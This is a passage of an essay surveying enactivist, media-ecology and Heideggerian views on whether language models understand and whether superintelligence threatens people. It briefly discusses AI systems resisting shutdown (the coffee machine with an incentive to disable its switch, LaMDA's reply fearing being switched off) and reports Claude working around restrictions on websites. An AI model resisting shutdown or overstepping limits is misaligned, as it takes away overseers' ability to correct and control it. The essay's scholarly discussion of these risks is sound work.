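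The findings do not refute Sahil, who predicted that models would protect themselves clumsily rather than not at all. But there may be a simpler reason why models usually accept being shut down. Another reader of Demski's essay argued that language models mostly pursue short-term results, while resisting shutdown makes sense for a system with long-term goals. The coffee machine has little to gain from disabling its switch if its task ends in a second. If this is right, models would become harder to switch off as companies gave them longer projects, even without developing any feeling for their hardware.

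Sahil does not conclude that people are safe, because he thinks an AI system could understand human values perfectly and still be indifferent to them. He regards any delay as time to build tools that extend what particular people can do rather than act in their place. Demski notes that the delay could last months, years or decades.

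## Do language models make sense of what they say?

Sahil thinks an AI system could understand human values perfectly and still be indifferent to them. Many enactivists would reply that a system indifferent to everything could not understand a value, or even a sentence. They used to infer that no such machine would ever talk well. Now that language models talk well, most enactivists who have written about them say fluent speech is no sign of understanding. At least one has concluded that the models do make sense of things.

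### Why fluent speech seemed to need a living speaker

Enactivists first applied the idea of sense-making to single cells, such as a bacterium evaluating sugar, and then extended it to people. In *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, Kartasheva thinks the concept now covers so many levels, from the biological to the existential, that it is hard to say where conversations with AI belong. Enactivists also disagree about which organisms make sense of things. In *Phenomenology and naturalism in autopoietic and radical enactivism*, Kee (2018) criticizes some of them for using "sense-making" in the same way for beings that feel and beings that do not.

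Suppose someone opens the front door to a visitor and says, "The baby's asleep." The visitor starts to whisper. A parent who says the same words to the other parent at nine in the evening may mean that they can finally watch a film. Listeners rarely get this wrong, because they know how much sleep and quiet matter to people. Enactivists thought that this understanding required a creature with needs of its own, and that a machine without any would soon fail to follow a conversation.

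For decades, machines struggled to stay coherent when they used language. According to Durt, Froese and Fuchs in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (2023), the classic arguments against AI, including those of Dreyfus and Searle, all assumed that a machine unable to understand meaning would be bad at language. They point out that if understanding and skill with language were that closely linked, the success of language models would be evidence that the models understand. Anyone who wants to deny that the models understand needs a different argument, and enactivists have offered several.

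### Can data capture a language?

In 2024 the cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued that enthusiasts for language models make two false assumptions. One is that a language such as English is a complete thing, whose essential features a model could capture. The other is that recorded data could contain all of it. Birhane and McGann think of language as something people do, like dancing. It involves their bodies, needs other people to take part, and can break down in ways that leave the speakers worse off. They find none of these features in language models.

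Their main example is "algospeak", the code that people use on social media to get past automatic moderation. Users who feared that a platform would hide posts about suicide began to write "unalive" instead of "kill". When a filter starts to catch one code word, people switch to another. They do this because they could otherwise lose an audience, an income or contact with others in the same situation. A record of last year's posts includes the code words people used then, but it doesn't include the pressure that will lead them to invent new ones.

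Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied that he knew of nobody who thought language models were complete in either sense. A model may not need to be complete, since no person knows all of English either. Models can also learn what "unalive" means from the posts that use it, and will invent a substitute if someone asks for one, but they have no reason of their own to do so. Birhane and McGann compare language models with aircraft, which fly without doing what birds do. The comparison fits their view that engineers and enactivists are interested in different things, but it is awkward for critics of the models because aircraft do fly.

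### Does prediction amount to knowledge?

Yale researchers Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul have suggested that language models know how to carry out tasks and may even know something about the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), answered that "the map does not know the way home". People need knowledge to make and use a map, but the map itself has none. They say the same of language models, which perform people's tasks and have no tasks of their own. They argue that Yildirim and Paul's view requires three leaps of faith: that a model of something can become the thing it models, that predicting the next word can lead to knowledge of causes, and that a language model is an agent.

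Goddu and colleagues support only the second leap with an example, which resembles Rafiee and Sutton's traffic lights. Someone watching coloured lights on a wall can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would change them. Goddu and colleagues think children acquire the idea of a cause by acting and by watching other people act for a purpose, and that no amount of prediction could replace that experience.

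A language model is better placed than the person watching the wall, because people write about what they did and what happened next. Its training text includes repair manuals, accounts of failed recipes and reports of experiments. Prediction can also lead a system to represent more than the sequence it receives. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

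Agents built on language models can also intervene. A coding agent can change one line of a program, run it again and check whether the fault is gone, which is a simple experiment on a cause. Goddu and colleagues could say that the experiment is part of our task and not the agent's, but then their argument depends on the claim that models are not agents, and the lights on the wall do not strengthen it. The comparison with a map is also less informative than it looks, because a satellite navigation system has no destination of its own either, yet it works out the route, which a driver using a map has to do.

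### Where the sense comes from

Durt and colleagues agree that language models understand nothing, but they ask why the models are so good at producing language. If meaning lay entirely outside the form of language, a system trained only on that form should not be able to produce new sentences that make sense. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that meaning comes from how people use words in their lives. Writing preserves part of that use, so a model that captures the statistical patterns in writing also captures some of the meaning, though incompletely and with distortions.

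They compare a language to a glove that has been shaped by the movements of many hands and guides the next hand to enter it. In this comparison, a language model is the same glove moved by motors, with no hand inside. People are used to seeing hands in gloves, so they find it hard not to see one in this glove too.

In 2022 Google's model LaMDA generated a reply to an engineer describing a very deep fear of being shut down, and he came to believe that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues trace the reply to a cliché familiar from HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it. They also gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences during the Covid pandemic, and its answer described increased anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. They conclude that "convincing talk of subjective experience does not require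 subjective experience". They add that much of what people say is just as mechanical, which is one reason it is hard to tell models and people apart.

Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, separates a sentence's context, the situation in which someone uses it, from its co-text, the words around it. A language model has only co-text, but Durt thinks this makes up for the missing context remarkably well, because people's patterns of writing are connected to the situations they were writing about.

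Durt and colleagues' account improves on the older ones because it explains why language models succeed. It also removes some of the old evidence that a speaker must be alive. If patterns are enough for fluent speech, the clumsy programs of earlier decades may have failed because they lacked those patterns. The account is less helpful about the models' limits. Durt and colleagues expect mostly stereotyped text, with occasional inventions when old pieces are combined in a new way. But nearly every new sentence is a new arrangement of old words, so we can't use this account to predict what a model will be unable to write.

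### Is a language model an agent?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, worry that critics who call the models parrots or mere statistics will underrate them. They agree with Goddu and colleagues that a language model is not an agent, but they reach that conclusion by applying three explicit conditions, and then ask what it is instead. The conditions come from a 2009 paper that Barandiaran wrote with other enactivists:

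| Condition | A bacterium swimming towards sugar | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | People build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether "it" is the text, the network or the hardware |
| Normativity: what counts as success or failure for the system depends on what it needs to keep going | Nutrients sustain it and poisons damage it | Developers choose the measure of error, and failure does not put it at risk |
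| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does | It adjusts its own swimming | It waits for a prompt, though its own output then affects what it writes next |

The third condition is needed because a creature can benefit from something without doing it, as a patient does when a nurse takes care of him. None of the conditions refers to metabolism, and Barandiaran and Almendros think that habits can also sustain themselves and give rise to standards. A person who thinks of herself as a philosopher wants her next paper to be good for reasons that have little to do with staying fed. Their view is therefore more open than Jaeger's to an agent that is not a self-producing cell, although they doubt that systems like today's could ever have a living body.

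Barandiaran and Almendros judge that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly meets the third. The model takes the words it has already produced as input when it generates the next one, and engineers have added stored notes, plans and software tools. They compare ChatGPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to direct himself.

They call what remains an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". Its sentences have the shape of purposeful writing because the people who wrote the library had purposes. The user supplies much of the rest. People can imagine a conversation with an absent friend, filling in the friend's half themselves. They do something similar with ChatGPT, except that the other half comes from outside.

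Some of their evidence is out of date. They observed that a model can find its mistake when asked but never notices it otherwise, and took this as a sign that models lack norms. They also expected small errors to ruin long tasks, and joked about a 98% accurate cook who ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a 50-step task goes right 98% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole task succeeds only about 36% of the time. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had started to stop and re-examine its reasoning during training, without being directly taught to. Agents can now finish a day's programming, which they could not do if they never caught their own errors.

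Models that check their code can notice and correct mistakes without having norms of their own in the enactivist sense. They don't thereby meet the second condition, because they are applying a standard that their developers rewarded and lose nothing if the code fails. Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether a machine could carry out long tasks efficiently without being a genuine agent. By their definition of an agent, it now can. They also suggested that the lack of agency might be a deliberate safety feature, since a being that makes its own norms might revolt. Russell's coffee machine is a reason not to rely on that lack for safety, because it had no norms of its own but still had an incentive to disable its switch.

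### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, who works on embodied cognition at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, was one of the three authors who compared language models to an empty glove. An earlier version of that paper had the blunter title *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*. He has since changed his mind. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents his fellow enactivists with a dilemma, which comes from three statements that cannot all be true:

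1. Only a living being can make sense of anything.
2. Nothing can be as competent with language as people are unless it makes sense of things.
3. Language models have that competence and are not alive.

One way to resolve the conflict is to deny the third statement. In *The Blind Spot* (2024), Thompson and the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser maintained that no AI system comes close to picking out what is relevant as people do. Froese thinks much of this claim's force came from the failures of earlier AI. He argues that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, which makes it harder to insist that they are mindless. An enactivist who accepts this has to give up one of the other two statements.

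To give up the second, enactivists would have to say that competence with language never required sense-making, which Froese believes is too large a concession. The main claim of *The Blind Spot* is that human thinking cannot be separated from lived experience. Frank wrote in Big Think that experience comes before every idea and theory people have, so he objects even to saying that chatbots "hallucinate". If a machine can hold a conversation without any experience, a sceptic will ask whether experience contributes anything when two people talk or merely accompanies the conversation.

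Froese therefore gives up the first statement. He proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. Enactivists would then have to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

Taking the second option seems to mean giving up less than he suggests. Most people need pencil and paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. A calculator doesn't, but this does not show that the pencil and paper contribute nothing when a person does the sum. Similarly, human conversation might depend on experience from beginning to end, even if a machine produces similar sentences in another way. An enactivist who took this view could keep the whole theory of how living things think, but could no longer predict from that theory alone what a machine will be unable to do.

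His own choice also creates a problem. Enactivists explained why anything matters to a cell by pointing out that it falls apart unless it keeps itself going. A language model does not fall apart when nobody uses it. If it makes sense of things anyway, enactivists need another way to tell a sense-maker from a thermostat. Having a technological body is not enough to distinguish them, because Barandiaran and Almendros count the training text, the interface and the computers as kinds of embodiment and still deny that the model is an agent.

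David Chalmers, a philosopher outside the tradition, doubts in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that understanding requires senses or a body. He suggests that an AI system without senses could reason about mathematics and its own existence. He adds that models trained on images, or to control robots, already have some of what critics say language models lack.

Thompson does not appear to have answered Froese in print, but his letter with Goddu and Noë suggests he might reply that if a model is a tool, the competence belongs to the living people who made it and use it. The account by Durt and colleagues, which Froese co-wrote, supports a similar reply. On this view, competence with language does require sense-making, but the writers of the training text have already done part of it and the reader does the rest.

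This is the best way out of the dilemma, since it keeps everything enactivists say about living speakers and still explains the machines' fluency. It works less well the more a system learns from its own attempts. A model that practises mathematics against a proof-checking program still starts from human writing, but it learns to do some things that nobody had written down. Enactivists could reply that people built the checker and chose the task, but their contribution would be too remote to explain why a particular step in a proof was a good one.

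### Cognition without a self

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, avoids the dilemma by separating cognition from both life and consciousness. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". To count as cognitive, a system must sense, interpret, respond flexibly, anticipate and learn.

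Hayles first tests these criteria on living things. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of several frogs and put paper soaked in acid on their bellies. Each frog still moved a leg to wipe the acid away, and used the other leg if he had cut off the first. Hayles does not count this as cognition, because the response was automatic and the frogs could neither anticipate nor learn. She does count plants as cognitive. If someone turns a young sunflower round during the night, it adjusts within a few days to face the sunrise again.

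Language models pass as well, with one adjustment. They cannot sense the buildings full of computers they run on, so Hayles says they sense a "conceptual environment" made up of what they have extracted from human writing. They also give varied answers, anticipate how people will react, and have learned to use language. Some critics say the models' words mean nothing because the models have never encountered the things the words stand for. Hayles replies that words also get meaning from other words, since otherwise there would be no dictionaries. A model that places "cat" near "kitten", and relates them as it relates "adult" to "child", has learned something about families.

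She still denies that the models have selves in the human sense. They have no emotions or physical experience, and when she was writing they kept no memory from one session to the next. They know people as a zoologist knows bats, extensively but from the outside. Because they model language and not the world, she thinks they are unreliable about what words refer to and that people still need to check them.

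Learning is the hardest of Hayles's criteria for a language model to meet. She says that yeast which prepares for heat as fermentation begins has adapted rather than learned, because the preparation is in its genes. A finished language model is similar, since its developers usually fix its connections before anyone uses it. But it can pick up a new word or rule within a conversation, and companies have since given chatbots notes from earlier conversations. The models probably meet the criterion, though more narrowly than she suggests.

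Hayles and Froese both credit language models with more than Thompson does, but only Froese has to revise his theory to do it, because Hayles never made cognition depend on a creature's need to keep itself alive. A system can therefore meet all five of her criteria and have nothing at stake, so her conclusion should not trouble an enactivist very much.

### What could settle the matter

An experiment on whether language models make sense of what they say would have to test whether having something at stake affects what a system can do. A model's own testimony will not help, as the answer about intrusive thoughts shows. More fluent conversation will not help either, because every writer discussed here can now explain it.

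Algospeak suggests an experiment. Researchers could put groups of AI agents in a chat room with a filter that keeps learning their code words, and give them a task they can complete only by getting messages past it. Some groups would have a budget that shrank with each failure, and would shut down permanently when it ran out. The others would have the same information and training, but failure would have no consequences for them. If the groups at risk became better at inventing codes, and at handling other situations nobody had prepared them for, enactivists could fairly claim that precariousness contributes to intelligence rather than merely accompanying it. If there were no difference, the second of Froese's three statements would look even weaker.

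The experiment could not show whether any of the agents felt anything, and it might not settle whether a model is a new kind of sense-maker or a competent machine that makes no sense of anything. The answer depends partly on which features of sense-making enactivists decide to treat as essential, so people could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is a sense-maker.

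The claim that language models have no mind bears on what they can do only where someone derives a limit from it. Goddu and colleagues said that prediction could not lead to a grasp of causes, and Barandiaran and Almendros doubted that automata could manage long tasks. Both limits now look doubtful, and the systems did not have to become agents in the enactivist sense first. The claim matters more directly for other questions, such as whether someone could wrong a language model by deleting it, or whether to treat what it promises as a real promise.

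Language models can be dangerous even if they don't make sense of what they say. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that people in power have always depended on other people, who can disobey, and that language automata remove this dependence. A government that replaced its censors with language models would no longer have to worry that some might refuse, and the people it censored would be no safer if the models understood nothing they read.

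## Media ecology on what comparisons of humans and computers leave out

If a government replaced its censors with language models, the censorship office would change even if the models made the same decisions, because nobody there could refuse an order. Media ecologists look for effects like this, which depend more on a technology's place in society than on how well it works. Braga and Logan have instead used media ecology mainly to argue that computers will never match human intelligence. Their argument is weaker than the one about society, and it makes less use of what is distinctive in media ecology.

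### McLuhan, Postman and Ellul

McLuhan borrowed the terms "figure" and "ground" from psychologists who studied how people see patterns. In a well-known drawing that can look like a vase or two faces, anyone who sees the vase treats the faces as background. McLuhan used "figure" for whatever people attend to and "ground" for the surroundings that give it its effect. *The Medium is the Mess-iah* (Logan, 2018) quotes McLuhan's example of the car, whose medium is "the highway, the factories, and the oil companies". Comparing a car with a horse only by speed would leave out changes such as the growth of suburbs.

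McLuhan also held that every technology extends a human faculty, as the wheel extends the foot. He thought extending a faculty tends to dull it, so people who drive everywhere get worse at walking. A technology pushed to its limit may also do the opposite of what people wanted from it. Cars give their owners speed and freedom, but when everyone has one, they cause traffic jams. In *Laws of Media* (1988), McLuhan and his son Eric turned these ideas into four questions to ask about any technology: what it enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back from the past, and what it turns into when pushed to its limit.

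Postman said in a 1998 talk that technological change "is not additive; it is ecological". He compared it to a drop of red dye that colours all the water in a beaker. Europe after the printing press, he said, was a different Europe, not the old one with presses added.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whom media ecologists often count as one of their own, argued that nobody directs such changes as a whole, although people make each of the decisions involved. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including methods of accounting and management. He thought that once someone has shown that a method works better, people no longer really choose it, because anyone who declines it will fall behind. Each technique also causes problems that call for more techniques, as cars led to traffic lights and then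 to traffic engineers.

These ideas are more useful for deciding what to examine than for predicting what will happen. McLuhan did not explain how to recognise a technology's limit beforehand, so almost any disappointment can count as a reversal.

### Computation as a figure without a ground

In their editorial for *AI and the Singularity*, Braga and Logan say that believers in the singularity treat artificial intelligence "as a figure without a ground". The figure is logic and computation. The ground is a list of nineteen human traits, from curiosity and imagination to judgement and humour. Their argument has three steps:

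1. Human intelligence depends on these traits as well as on computation.
2. The traits are unique to humans, so computers cannot have them.
3. Computers will therefore never be more intelligent than people.

Logan defends the second step in his other essays. In *The Medium is the Mess-iah* he writes that wisdom requires values and that "computers cannot have values", but he does not explain why they cannot. *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* argues that the purpose of thinking is to preserve a self, so a computer cannot think because it has no sense of being a self. This is close to the enactivist view and has the same difficulty with a mathematician's thoughts about prime numbers. Logan adds that computers could never reach human intelligence because they lack emotions, but he qualifies this with "at least, at the current level of the development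 of computer technology", which limits the claim to the machines of 2017.

Logan's best evidence concerns emotion. His essay on consciousness ends with a passage from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who held that emotion is "always in the loop of reason". Damasio had studied patients whose brain injuries blunted their emotions but left their intelligence test scores intact. They made ruinous decisions about money and work, and one spent nearly half an hour weighing up two dates for his next appointment. These cases suggest that the ability to calculate isn't enough for good decisions. But they show how a human brain sets priorities, and a machine may do it differently. A chess program, for example, does it without emotion, by scoring each position and no longer examining the poor ones.

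Braga and Logan have also changed what McLuhan meant by ground. For McLuhan, the ground of the car is outside it, in roads and oil companies, but Braga and Logan's ground is inside the person. In McLuhan's sense, the ground of a language model would include data centres, the writing it learned from and the offices that use it. The claim that human intelligence depends on nineteen traits is a psychological one, and it needs evidence from psychology and from tests of machines.

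Logan also argues that belief in the singularity is religious. He casts the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its John the Baptist, and compares the hope of uploading one's brain to a computer with the Christian hope of eternal life. The comparison fits people who look forward to the singularity, but it does not affect Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which someone could accept while dreading the result. One of Logan's own examples, the writer Sam Harris, was giving a warning when he said that people seem to be building a god and should ask whether it will be a good one.

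### Nineteen traits

Each of the nineteen traits on the list could refer to something a machine does or something it feels. The table groups the traits and separates these two meanings.

| Traits | What machines can do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Seek out situations they cannot yet predict | Whether anything interests them |
| Imagination, intuition | Find new constructions in mathematics and promising moves in chess | Whether they have anything like a mental picture or a hunch |
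| Aesthetics, humour | Write poems and jokes that people rate highly | Whether they enjoy either |
| Purpose, objectives, goals, telos (an end or purpose) | Pursue a task for a day and set intermediate goals | Whether any goal is their own |
| Values, morality, wisdom, judgement | Give advice that people respect, though their conduct is less reliable | Whether they care about doing right |
| Experience | Improve with practice | Whether there is anything it is like to be them |
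| Emotions, passion, desires, pleasure, joy | Recognise and display emotion | Whether they feel it |

Engineers have built a simple form of curiosity by rewarding a program for reaching situations that it predicts badly. This helps in video games where points are rare, because the program keeps exploring even when it isn't scoring. But if it finds a television showing random pictures, it may stop and watch indefinitely because it can never predict the next one, whereas a child would get bored. Later methods reduce this problem, but the problem shows that a program can have a useful part of a trait without the rest.

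Aesthetics and humour have proved easier for computers than the list implies. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The participants did slightly worse than chance, and rated ChatGPT's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Most of them were not experts and may simply have preferred easier poems. That year Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as those of ordinary people, and its satirical headlines as funny as those in *The Onion*. Both experiments used models much weaker than today's.

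Moral judgement covers both the advice one gives and how one acts. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Those ratings don't show that a model would follow the advice, and Claude's habit of working around restrictions on real websites suggests that it sometimes would not. Braga and Logan have identified a real weakness in machines here, but it isn't reassuring, because a very capable system without reliable values is what alignment researchers fear.

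Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, quotes the list of traits in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He takes it as a claim that AI cannot come up with new plans, and replies that modern systems already do. He adds that most safety researchers aren't worried about a deadly superintelligence "not having a superior sense of humor". This answer is too brief for a list of nineteen traits, several of which have nothing to do with planning. But he is right that a machine could lack most of them and still be dangerous.

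Performance tests cannot show whether a machine has the five traits in the table's last row. *Love, Emotion and the Singularity* (2018), by the independent researcher Brett Lunceford, continues Braga and Logan's discussion, focusing on romantic love. Lunceford describes love as a mixture of hormones, memory and signals from another person's body, and argues that it evolved to keep couples together while they raised helpless children, a need that machines don't have. When SoftBank introduced its robot Pepper, the company's chief executive said it was giving the robot a heart. Lunceford replies that Pepper's emotional cues show only the extent of its programming.

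His conclusion is narrower than Logan's. He thinks that a machine able to surpass people emotionally would have to be partly biological, so he expects that any singularity of that kind would involve a cyborg. He is explicitly arguing against people such as Kurzweil who claim that machines will match human emotional intelligence. His argument has some force against Kurzweil but none against Bostrom or Russell, who warn about machines that could be dangerous without feeling emotions such as love.

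### A signal from two neutron stars

Braga and Logan's main evidence for "never" comes from astronomy. On 17 August 2017, gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars reached Earth. Detectors at Hanford in Washington, at Livingston in Louisiana and near Pisa in Italy could have recorded them, but the automatic system reported a signal only at Hanford. The Pisa detector could barely detect waves from that direction, and the software had rejected the Livingston data because of a burst of noise. Reed Essick, a scientist, checked the Livingston data himself and found the signal.

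The editorial quotes the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel, who wrote that the discovery would have been lost if people had left the search to algorithms. Braga and Logan conclude that AI works best in combination with people and "will never entirely replace human intelligence".

Scientists did make an essential contribution. The discovery paper, *GW170817* (2017), reports that visual inspection showed a clear signal at both American detectors. *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817* (2018) says that manual checks, along with automated monitors, revealed both the signal at Livingston and the noise there, which came about 1.1 seconds before the stars merged. But a program raised the first alarm by matching the Hanford data against wave shapes that physicists had calculated from equations. Unlike a neural network, it had not learned what to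 look for. People had also written the rule that rejected noisy data, which was too strict for this case.

Later programs have done better on the same data. *Realtime search for compact binary mergers in Advanced LIGO and Virgo's third observing run* (2020) describes one that removes such noise automatically. At first it still could not pair the two American detectors, because a separate warning marked the Livingston data as unreliable, so it reported the event from Hanford alone. Extrapolating from a few months of data, it estimated that chance would produce so strong a candidate about once in a billion years. *Binary Neutron Star Merger Search Pipeline Powered by Deep Learning* (2024) tested a neural network, trained on a later set of observations, without removing the noise first. The network's output rose when the signal arrived but did not respond to the noise.

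The developers of both programs already knew about the event, so these were not independent discoveries, but they do show that engineers could correct the fault that Braga and Logan offered as evidence of a permanent limit. One program's mistake in 2017 could not have shown what no program will be able to do. The editorial's abstract is more careful and says that nobody can reach a conclusion because AI is still in its infancy.

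The claim that people and AI work best together is easier to test. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, a human partner like Essick is valuable as long as he can spot things the program can't detect, and that will happen less often as the program improves.

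### Replies in the special issue

Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) cites Logan among those who think consciousness matters to whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Baum reports the usual answer, that a computer's capacity to affect the world is what matters. An AI system could also harm people without any desire to harm them, because they were in the way of some other goal. Baum says one party must be misinformed, but he quotes David Chalmers's view that the matter is not entirely settled and does not formally take a side.

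The answer he reports is a good reply to the claim that there is no threat, and Russell's coffee machine illustrates it. It works without showing that a computer could be conscious.

Baum has also considered how people might use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. Tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same about global warming. Both campaigns helped to delay regulation. Baum thought that AI companies might one day have a similar motive, and that AI researchers might play down superintelligence to protect their field from another round of broken promises. In 2018 he saw only hints of this. He did not accuse Logan of it, and a bad motive would not make an argument wrong. Still, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would find it convenient to claim that machines will never match us. The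 media ecologists' other argument would be less useful to such a company, because that argument implies that AI deserves scrutiny now.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2018) appeared in Braga and Logan's special issue, but it replies to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, not to them. Walsh accepted that machines may surpass people but doubted that they would then improve explosively. One of his reasons was diminishing returns. The easy improvements come first, so a machine might keep improving itself forever without getting past a certain level.

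Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Each term is smaller than the last, yet the total eventually exceeds any number. This shows that diminishing returns do not necessarily impose a limit. It does not support an intelligence explosion, because a machine that improved this way would do so extremely slowly. The series first passes 10 at the 12,367th term, and it takes more than 272 million terms to pass 20.

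Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Yampolskiy replies, much as Good would have, that a superintelligence could design better successors. He admits that whether such improvement is possible remains speculation, and calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six he discusses. The dispute is about speed, and neither position supports Braga and Logan's argument, since both allow that machines may overtake people.

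Another contributor, the media scholar Andrey Miroshnichenko, expected software that writes news stories to replace journalists whether or not it was creative. Many people thought journalism was safe from automation because it is creative, but he answered that readers often cannot tell a machine's report from a person's, and often do not care. His argument moves the question from the machine's abilities to what readers and publishers will accept.

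### What AI changes whatever it can do

That way of putting the question leads to an argument that Braga and Logan could have made without setting any limit on machines:

1. When many people use a technology, it changes what they practise, what they expect and what they reward.
2. Those changes also affect people who don't use it.
3. They depend on how people use the machine, and can happen whether or not it understands anything or surpasses anyone.
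4. So comparing the abilities of machines and people can't tell a society whether it will be better off with the machines.

Job application letters are a good example. In 2025 the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied a website where freelancers apply for jobs. Before language models, writing a letter specifically for a job took effort, and employers reasonably treated such a letter as a sign of a good worker. Afterwards anyone could produce one in seconds. Using an economic model fitted to the site's data, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if letters no longer helped employers identify good workers, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

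McLuhan's four questions fit this case. The language model enhances an applicant's power to persuade and makes effort obsolete as a signal. It may bring back the personal recommendation, since employers need some other way to judge people. When every applicant uses it, well-written letters no longer persuade employers. Postman's point also holds, because a careful writer who has never used a chatbot loses work too. A machine of ordinary ability is enough to cause all these effects.

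Other research finds changes in a group that can't be seen by studying one person at a time. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with help as better, but those stories were also more alike. A comparison of single stories would favour the machine, while someone reading the whole collection might notice the lack of variety. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release, which suggests that people had begun to talk a little like it.

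Miroshnichenko, who now writes as Andrey Mir, starts from Logan's early work, which held that alphabetic writing encouraged abstract thought and helped make science and written law possible. In *Digital Future in the Rearview Mirror* (2024) and *The Digital Reversal* (2025), he argues that digital media are reversing the effects of literacy, so that people respond to one another quickly and emotionally, as in an oral culture, but at a distance and in enormous numbers. Stiegler, in his work on technology and memory, was similarly concerned with what people lose when they hand their knowledge over to devices.

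The evidence for smaller changes doesn't establish anything so broad. People can use "delve" more often, or write stories that resemble one another, without reasoning any less clearly. Mir's thesis is hard to test because it covers several thousand years and many causes. Postman's claim, taken literally, has a similar problem, because many inventions have changed very little. Media ecologists are most convincing when they can say which practice changed, who gained and who lost.

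Ellul's idea applies most directly to attempts to build superintelligence. A company may believe that the technology is dangerous and still build it, because otherwise a less careful rival will get there first. If several companies reason like this, all of them go ahead, including any that would have preferred to wait. Ellul exaggerated if he meant that nobody can ever stop such a process. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although the chemicals worked well and were profitable. Ellul denied being a fatalist and said that people could change the outcome if they recognised what was happening.

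This argument gives some support to the wrong-aim claim, since it describes harms that a machine could cause by succeeding. It does not show that the harms would outweigh the benefits. Postman thought every technology both gives and takes away, and a superintelligence that cured diseases would give a great deal. The argument does not support the no-threat claim, because it describes how people could lose control without any machine trying to take it, which some alignment researchers call gradual disempowerment. The port authority might hand its planning to an AI system because rival ports had already done so, and the rivals might give the same reason. The fishing village could then disappear even though nobody at any of the ports had wanted to hand planning to an AI system.

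## Heidegger, Stiegler and Hui on technology and thought

If every port hands its planning to an AI system because rival ports have done so, competition explains the decision, but not why everyone involved already thought of the coast as capacity for moving cargo and the fishing village as an obstacle. Heidegger believed that modern technology was essentially this way of thinking, and that it was older than the machines. Stiegler and Hui learned from his work but disagreed with him about what thinking is. None of the three regards a superintelligence as the highest form of thought.

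### A power station on the Rhine

Heidegger set out his view in *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture. His best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. To the people who run the plant, the river is a supply of water pressure that turns turbines, producing current that the grid sends wherever customers want it. An old wooden bridge joins the two banks and otherwise leaves the river alone. The plant, by contrast, changes what the river is for people, because it now matters for how much water it carries and how far the water falls. Heidegger considered the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answered that perhaps it is, but mainly as something the holiday industry supplies to tour groups.

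Heidegger gave the name "enframing" to the disposition behind all this. People under its influence treat everything as stock to be kept and used on demand. Coal becomes stored heat, a forest becomes a supply of cellulose for paper, and employers speak of human resources. Heidegger thought that nobody had invented enframing or decided to adopt it, and that it was already present in seventeenth-century physics, which described nature as a system of forces that people could calculate in advance. He warned that people might come to regard themselves as stock, and that they might forget anyone had ever seen a river differently.

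In a speech in his home town in 1955, Heidegger contrasted two kinds of thinking. Calculative thinking starts from given aims and works out how to achieve them, with or without numbers. An engineer thinks this way when asking how much more power a higher dam would produce. Meditative thinking stays with questions that have no practical result, such as what it means for the people along the Rhine that their river has become a power supply. Heidegger said that people need both, but he feared that calculation would succeed so well that they would one day accept it as the only kind of thinking. Still, he called blind attacks on technology foolish and advised people to use its devices while staying free to put them down.

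Enframing is such a broad concept that it can hide important differences. In 1949 Heidegger, who had been a member of the Nazi Party until 1945, said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. A concept that covers both cannot by itself explain which uses of technology are wrong.

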